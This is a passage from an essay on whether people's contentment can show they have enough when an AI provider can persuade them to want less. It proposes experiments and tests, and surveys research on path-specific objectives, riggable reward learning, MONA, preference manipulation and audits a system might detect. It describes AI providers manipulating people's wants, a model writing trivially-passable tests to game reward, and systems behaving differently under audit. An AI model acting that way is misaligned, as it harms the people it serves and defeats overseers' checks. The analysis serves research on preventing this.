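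I expect these doubts to hold best where the need is serious. Nothing in this research suggests that present AI systems could persuade Mara to stop minding an untreated infection for a year. They might well persuade the nurse to stop minding that she has no garden, especially if they raised the subject often and she had never felt strongly about it. A provider that talks to someone for decades is a much more powerful influence than any researchers have tested, so even the more reassuring results don't justify confidence about its effects.

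### The experiment that is missing

To test whether persuasion can replace supply, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. They could randomly divide people into four groups, give everyone an AI assistant, and pay them a monthly sum on top of their usual income for a year.

| Group | Monthly payment | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | £100 | ordinary help |
| Supply | £150 | ordinary help |
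| Persuasion | £100 | also tries to make people content with £100 |
| Open persuasion | £100 | does the same, but first explains that this would save £50 |

People in every group could apply for a further £50 a month by filling in a form. The researchers would pay successful applicants a lump sum after the study ended, so that nobody's holdings changed during it. If 60 per cent of the baseline group applied, 40 per cent of the supply group and 50 per cent of the persuasion group, persuasion would have reduced applications by half as much as an extra £50 a month. Persuasion would then be worth roughly £25 a month to a provider, and it would be cheaper than supply if the conversations cost less than that. The open persuasion group would show how much of the effect depended on hiding the aim.

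Even contented people would fill in the form if it took ten seconds, just as Frankfurt's contented man would pick up money from the pavement. But if it took a whole day, people who badly wanted more might give up, and the researchers would mistake their discouragement for contentment. The researchers could vary the form's length at random, and have someone unconnected with the assistant ask people privately whether they would like more.

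The conversations would stop after a year, and the researchers would ask everyone again a year later. Lasting effects would be expensive to find. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in applications from 60 to 50 per cent would take about 390 people per group, while detecting a fall from 60 to 58 per cent would take about 9,500.

The experiment would be most useful if it also recorded what people wanted the money for. Some might want to buy better coffee and others to see a dentist, and the results would show whether persuasion worked equally well on both groups.

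Researchers could not ethically talk someone out of seeing a dentist, however, so the experiment would have to leave people who need one out of the persuasion groups or treat their teeth first. For serious needs, the best available evidence would probably come from organisations that decide to use chatbots for complaints for their own reasons. A large landlord might introduce one district by district. Researchers could measure the damp in each flat with instruments, rather than rely on tenants' reports, and see whether tenants in the districts with the chatbot stopped complaining while their walls stayed wet. Because tenants might stop complaining about damp that still bothers them, researchers would also have to visit them and ask.

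## What a test would need so that persuasion alone could not pass it

A provider can change the result of an attitude-only test by changing people's attitudes. A damp meter, by contrast, gives the same reading whether or not a chatbot has talked the tenant out of complaining. Seven requirements would help, though a persuasive provider could get around any one of them, and each has drawbacks, often for the people it protects.

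### A standard the provider cannot move

On one reading of Frankfurt's definition, a person has enough when it is reasonable for them to be content. Mara then has too little as long as her chest infection gives her good reason to be discontented, whatever she feels. This protects her only if the provider can't also change what counts as a good reason. People outside the provider's influence would have to set that standard, preferably before they know whose claims it will apply to.

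The provider could instead persuade the people who set the standard. If a panel of nine sets it for the invented town, where supplying everyone costs $6,000, the provider could spend up to $666 on each member and still spend less than it would on supplying the town. Choosing members at random and keeping them away from the provider's systems would make this harder, though not impossible.

A test could do without a panel by defining good reasons as those a person would have if she were calm, well informed and under no pressure, but somebody would still have to choose that standard. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues point out that such a definition already depends on preferences about which preferences should count. Some people feel that they find out what they really want in the more emotional parts of their lives. Any choice will therefore leave some people living under a standard they would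 have rejected.

### A floor that contentment cannot waive

An objective floor limits how much a provider can save by persuading people to want less. In the same town, 1,000 people each have 4 units and want 10, and each unit costs $1. With no floor, persuading all of them to be content with 4 saves the provider a net $5,500. With a floor of 7 units, the provider has to supply 3 more to each person whatever they feel, so persuading them to do without the other 3 saves only $2,500. With a floor of 9.5, persuasion saves nothing.

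The floor has to apply separately to each important good, as Axelsen and Nielsen's does. Ruan proposes a similar rule for economic value, under which gains elsewhere can't make up for falling short of certain critical thresholds.

A provider could respect the floor and still keep Mara from seeing a doctor. If the floor guarantees only opportunities, as Axelsen and Nielsen propose, the provider can open a clinic and then tell her that most chest infections clear up by themselves. Someone would have to check whether people use what the floor guarantees. If nine in ten people with Mara's symptoms see a doctor in other towns and only two in ten do in hers, the clinic's existence is very weak evidence that people there have enough. The floor also has to include funding for things that some people sincerely don't want, because a clinic that Clare never visits still needs a doctor.

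### Knowing the alternatives and what more would cost

Dora's contentment with her village would be better evidence if she knew about the town. She would also need to know who would have less if she were given more, and how much less. Suppose Ana settles for 80 units because she believes another 20 would be taken from a children's hospital. If they would actually come from the provider's million, her sacrifice doesn't help any children.

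People also need to know the provider's methods. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) describes systems that model a person's changing state and can identify when she is most open to changing her behaviour. It holds that she has a claim to know which channel a recommendation works through, what evidence supports it and what objective it serves. In Ana's case, that might mean telling her that the provider brings up her 80 units late at night because she gives in more easily when she is tired.

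A provider could disclose all this and overwhelm Ana with the amount of information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell which of an AI persuader's many claims were false. Ana might learn more by spending a weekend with someone who lives on 100 units and doesn't work for the provider.

Knowledge can also make people unhappy, as it did the women in Andhra Pradesh who learned to be angry about their water. That was not a good reason to keep them ignorant, but a monk might reasonably not want to be reminded every month of what he is missing. It should be enough that he once knew and can ask again.

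### A provider that gains nothing from contentment

A provider can gain from contentment because its training rewards it when people say they are content, or because it keeps the units that contented people don't claim. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a chatbot's incentive to manipulate can come from its designer, or from the product or service the chatbot is part of. So removing contentment scores from training is not enough if the provider or its owner still keeps Ana's 20 units. Those units could go into a fund that neither of them controls.

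The training problem is more technical. Most ideas for dealing with it come from three proposals made between 2020 and 2024, which later researchers have built on.

### Rewarding supply but not persuasion

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system on only some of the effects of its actions. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's decisions to the things they affect, and from there to its reward. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. If a provider's reward depends on Ana's contentment, there are two such chains:

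- supply → holdings → contentment → reward
- conversation → wants → contentment → reward

The proposal would call Ana's wants a delicate state. It is hard to say what she ought to want, so nobody can write a good reward for it, and deliberate attempts to change her wants can easily do harm. The solution is to train the system as if its actions had no effect on her wants. The designers calculate the reward from the holdings an action actually produces, but use the wants Ana would have had if the provider had taken some default action instead.

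Suppose that the reward is 1 if Ana is content and 0 if she isn't, and that her wants would stay at 100 under the default action.

| What the provider does | Her holdings | Her wants afterwards | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Supplies 20 units | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuades her | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Cuts her to 60 and waits until she gets used to it | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |

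The provider gains nothing in the last case because the method also excludes the effect of holdings on wants. It therefore removes the reward both for persuading people that they have enough and for leaving them poor until they adapt.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The short path is then worth 10, while the long path is worth 1. An agent with an ordinary objective pushes the person, and one with a path-specific objective takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Similarly, a provider might never lower Ana's wants itself but withhold 20 units once somebody else had lowered them. Its owner could arrange for somebody else to lower them.

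A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say this kind of approach hides an incentive, whereas restricting what a system can do to people or penalising it for influencing them removes the incentive.

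It is also hard to know what Ana would have wanted under the default action. Experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The provider may be the only one with enough data to simulate her. Freezing her wants at their present level would be simpler, but if earlier conversations have already lowered them to 80, it would make the effect of that persuasion permanent.

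### Learning what is enough without steering the answer

A provider might learn from people what counts as enough, instead of starting with a fixed reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to follow, where banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would say banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

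They call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change what it will learn on average, as the child's do. A process is uninfluenceable if what the learner finds out depends only on facts about the world that its actions cannot change. A process that is not riggable can still be abused. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded for a Black win when it plays White, and for a White win when it plays Black. The chance of getting each reward is still one half, but the program can now succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

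A provider could aim to supply whatever Ana would have called enough if it had never spoken to her, so persuading her would achieve nothing. The idea comes from an example in which people tell a system to pursue a goal written in an envelope. The system can't influence a goal that somebody wrote an hour ago, but it can write the goal itself if told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. People could instead tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the system on. It could still write its own message, but the message would be no evidence of what that goal was.

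In one experiment, the learning agent avoids asking either parent. Both would say medicine, but an agent that has asked neither counts half of each reward. So it goes for the banker's money and scores 4.9 by its own count, although its correct score is −0.1. A provider that got partial credit for people it had never asked would have a similar reason to avoid anyone likely to complain, so the test should give it no credit for them.

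Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. This is awkward for a test of whether people have enough, because they should be able to change their minds about what enough is.

### Which of a person's judgements to serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways for a system to decide which of a person's changing preferences to serve. A system that serves the preferences she ends up with has an incentive to change them, while one that serves the preferences she started with may lock them in. For example, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the second kind of system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him believing and to convert him again if he loses interest.

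Serving people's early preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing after he has come to hate it. A system could instead serve the preferences people would have developed without it, but then it wouldn't help them develop better ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight approaches they consider either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

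Making a system plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. A system that plans far ahead has time to recover the early losses from changing someone. One that plans over a very short period may learn to offer clickbait, because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system only on the reward for its current step. Part of that reward is an overseer's approval of steps that seem likely to be useful later, which the overseer must give or withhold without seeing the results. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivial to pass. When trained with MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote much better programs.

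A provider that lowers Ana's wants before meeting them resembles the model that writes easy tests. Training with MONA would give it no incentive to lower her wants in March so that she would be easier to satisfy in June. It could still gain from a single soothing reply that won immediate approval, or from misleading the overseer. MONA may also prevent a system from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that multi-step cheating could return when approval depended on outcomes, so reports of contentment should not be used in a provider's training, but could go to the people who supervise it.

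*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will change what people want and tries to limit how they do it. One constraint caps the conflict a system may create between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. Another caps how dissatisfied she may be with the whole process, judged by the preferences she ends up with. But a provider that had taught Ana to be grateful would satisfy the second constraint, so she would need separate protection against manipulation. The paper's distinction between what an AI system does and how an interaction presents choices is more useful here, because institutions can control the presentation. Somebody other than the provider could decide when to ask Ana whether she has enough and how to word the question.

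Someone also has to check that the provider gains nothing from people's contentment. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an incentive that plays no part in a system's decisions, however people describe it, has zero elasticity, meaning that changing the incentive doesn't change the system's behaviour. Auditors could double the credit a copy of the provider gets for contentment and count its soothing replies. A rise from 10 to 13 in every hundred would be evidence that contentment still affects its decisions. But a capable system might recognise the audit and behave differently during it.

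Even if all this worked, a provider with no stake in people's contentment might not notice that their soup is cold. It needs some reason to respond to complaints, so rewarding it for improving what people have seems better than making it indifferent to how they feel.

### Comparison with people it has not influenced

Suppose that, among similar people who live on 80 units, 95 per cent of those who talk to the provider every day are content, but only 55 per cent of those who have never talked to it are. Something other than their holdings must explain the difference. It may be persuasion, or the provider may be good company. Either way, the 95 per cent figure is poor evidence that 80 units are enough.

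A test could also compare people with their earlier selves. At twenty, before she first talks to the provider, Ana could write down what she would mind losing. She could also record how she is willing to have her preferences formed, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues call preference-change preferences. She might accept being influenced by arguments but not by a system that works on her mood. This record should count as evidence but not as a veto, since people also change for good reasons. Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly argue against using a person's initial state as the baseline for harm, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good for them.

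Asking Ana again after a break from the provider avoids holding her to what she thought at twenty. A week might be too short, because nobody knows how long the effects of daily conversation with an AI persuader would last. The break can also mislead by making her seem less content than she was, since she may be unhappy only because she misses a companion she talked to every evening, as a smoker is irritable three days after giving up.

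A provider can influence people who never speak to it, through neighbours who do. Keeping a comparison group free of that influence would mean limiting whom its members talk to, and they might also miss good medical advice. They should at least get the same supplies as everyone else.

### Power to refuse, leave and reopen the question

Tomas is content behind a locked gate. If he could leave, refuse treatment and ask for a new decision about his supplies, his staying would be some evidence that the town suits him.

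In the supposed situation, the provider controls everything that people live on, so nobody can leave the provider by moving to another town it runs. A real power to leave requires resources that the provider doesn't control. For 50 people at a time to live away from the provider for a year on 100 units each, someone else would have to hold 5,000 units in reserve. Several providers might give people a choice, unless they cooperated or were copies of the same system. This requirement limits how much a provider may control, and people would probably have to secure that limit before they became dependent.

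Even when people have a reserve, a provider could talk them out of leaving or make leaving tedious. Behavioural scientists call this kind of friction "sludge", and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues describe audits that look for it. An auditor might find that accepting 80 units takes one word, while asking for 100 takes three forms and an interview with the AI.

Letting people reopen the question conflicts with the warning about learning processes that people can modify. If Ana can revise what counts as enough and the provider's reward follows her revision, the provider has a reason to influence what she says. She could instead take her request to an outside body that would order more supplies without changing the reward for past work. The provider would then have to plan for orders it couldn't predict. It might still try to persuade Ana not to ask, so the outside body should also review everyone's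 supplies every few years, whether or not they request it.

### Letting complaints open claims that contentment cannot close

The remaining requirement is that a person's discontent can open a claim to more, which others then have to examine, but contentment alone doesn't end a claim.

This asymmetry is justified because giving 20 units to someone who already has enough wastes them, but refusing a doctor to someone who is ill may kill her. The provider also has more reason to produce contentment than discontent, since contented people usually use fewer of its resources. Under this rule, Mara keeps her claim to a doctor even if the provider talks her out of her complaint.

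It might still stop anyone from hearing about Clare. Inspectors should therefore also visit people who haven't complained. If they visited a random tenth of households each year, a household would have about a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without a visit. Clare could send the inspectors away and keep the right to call them back.

People can gain by exaggerating. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator that infers people's preferences from their choices and offers incentives to match. Someone who already prefers the sustainable option can pretend otherwise in the hope of a better offer. To do so, she has to make choices she doesn't like, so pretending is worthwhile only if the likely improvement in the offer outweighs that loss.

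The same calculation applies to complaints. Suppose acting discontented is as bad for Ana as losing 5 units, but raises her chance of getting 20 more from 10 to 50 per cent. That gains her 8 units on average, so pretending is worthwhile. If inspectors are harder to fool and her chance rises only to 30 per cent, the average gain is 4 units, which is less than she loses. Making complaints more laborious would also discourage pretence, but it would discourage tired and ill people too. Examining what people have seems fairer than making them prove how discontented they are.

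### Five people and four tests

Suppose a test combines these requirements. An independent panel sets the floor at 80 units and decides that nobody has good reason to want more than 120, unless the units fail to measure something important. A person with fewer than 80 doesn't have enough, however she feels, and one with more than 120 does, though any complaint still gets a hearing. Between 80 and 120, whether she has enough depends on her own attitude, as it did for the nurse without a garden, but only if she knows the alternatives, nobody has manipulated her, and she is free to refuse, leave and reopen the question. If her contentment doesn't meet these conditions, her claim stays open.

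The five people below have the listed powers, except that Dora can't use an option she has never heard of.

- Clare has 85 units. She knows the town and has chosen a simple life.
- Dora has 85 units and is content, because the provider has hidden the town from her.
- Ana has 80 units. True arguments from both sides have persuaded her that she doesn't need 100, and the 20 units go to an independent fund.
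- Omar had 180 units until the provider cut them to 90. A companion system cheers him up whenever he mentions the loss, and he is content.
- Ben has 130 units and used to be content. A rival provider has shown him a stream of people with 300, and now he feels cheated.

| Person | Attitude-only | Origin condition | Objective floor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | enough | enough | enough | enough, and she can reopen the question |
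| Dora | enough | her contentment doesn't count | enough | open until she knows about the town |
| Ana | enough | enough | enough | enough, and she can reopen the question |
| Omar | enough | his contentment doesn't count | enough | open until he has spent time without the companion |
| Ben | not enough | not enough | enough | enough, unless a hearing finds a good reason for his complaint |

All of these people meet the floor, since Ana is exactly at it and the others are above it. It would have protected Omar if he had fallen from 140 to 70. But he may decide after a few months without the companion that 90 units suit him. He would then have enough according to the combined test, although he might still have a complaint about how the provider took the other 90.

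Ana's case is the most debatable because persuasion does change the result, though not alone, since she is also at the floor, has heard both sides and can change her mind. If the provider kept her 20 units, her claim should stay open at least until she had discussed the arguments with someone who had nothing to gain, just as a person signing away an inheritance should see her own lawyer.

Ben's case shows that an origin condition on contentment does not protect against manufactured discontent. Adding a matching condition that excludes complaints produced by a campaign would be dangerous, because the government programme in Andhra Pradesh also made people discontented, and they were right to be. A hearing can instead examine what Ben has and whether the rival told him anything true that matters.

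Some people could never pass the combined test in the middle range. A man with a severe cognitive disability may be happy with his carers but unable to understand the alternatives, so his claim would stay open for life. Somebody who knows him well and doesn't work for the provider would have to judge whether having more would help him, mainly from how he seems to feel day to day.

### When nobody is left to compare with

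If a provider reaches a tenth of the remaining unexposed people each year, about 12 per cent of the original group will still be unexposed after twenty years. Those people may be unusually distrustful or poor, so they are no longer a good comparison for everyone else. Eventually nobody may be left unexposed, and every child may grow up talking to the provider.

People could still consult records of what earlier generations said about living on 80 units, or use them to build a model of what someone like Ana would have said. But nobody could check the model against living people, and it would be least reliable about anything new. A few communities might agree to live without the provider's conversation, though their children would not have agreed to it. After that, the comparison would depend on breaks from the provider, which show what a person thinks when she goes without it for a while,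 not what she would have thought if she had grown up without it.

### Standards that outlive the people who set them

A panel that fixed the floor in 1926 would probably not have included a refrigerator, and might have considered it natural for women to earn less than men. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises alignment methods for assuming that values do not change, when they shift through cultural drift, between generations, and sometimes abruptly. A fixed floor that protects Ana from the provider may also prevent her granddaughter from correcting Ana's mistakes.

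A provider that has talked to a new generation since infancy may have influenced how that generation wants to revise the standard, so letting each generation revise it may not be enough. *Constructive Alignment* cites research on how the conditions of early life shape people's values, and the provider would supply many of those conditions. If someone raised this way says that nobody needs to be able to leave town, it may be impossible to tell whether they have learned something or the provider has taught them to be content with being unable to leave.

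One compromise would let later generations raise the floor freely, but lower it only after a long delay and with support from people who had spent time away from the provider. That would stop a quick campaign to lower it, but it would also make it hard to drop things people no longer need, and over centuries the floor might become absurdly high. Defining the floor by what goods are for would help, because a right to get around would stay relevant longer than a right to a car.

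### Whether it is still a contentment test

Below 80 units and above 120, contentment has little effect on the result of the combined test. Somebody has to defend both numbers, so Arneson's doubt about whether any particular level stands out applies again. A critic could fairly say that the result now depends mostly on a list of goods and freedoms.

A defender can reply that the list is about contentment, because it covers what a person would have good reason to mind lacking. This reply does more than reword the test, since it explains why a doctor belongs on the list and a fifth house doesn't. It also lets the nurse decide about her garden. But it differs greatly from Frankfurt's account, in which nobody had to inspect the contented man.

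The further apart the two numbers are, the more contentment decides. If each unit costs $1, a provider that got past every check could save up to $40 a person by persuading people who want 120 units to settle for 80. Moving the numbers to 95 and 105 would reduce that to $10, but the panel would then decide about most people's gardens.
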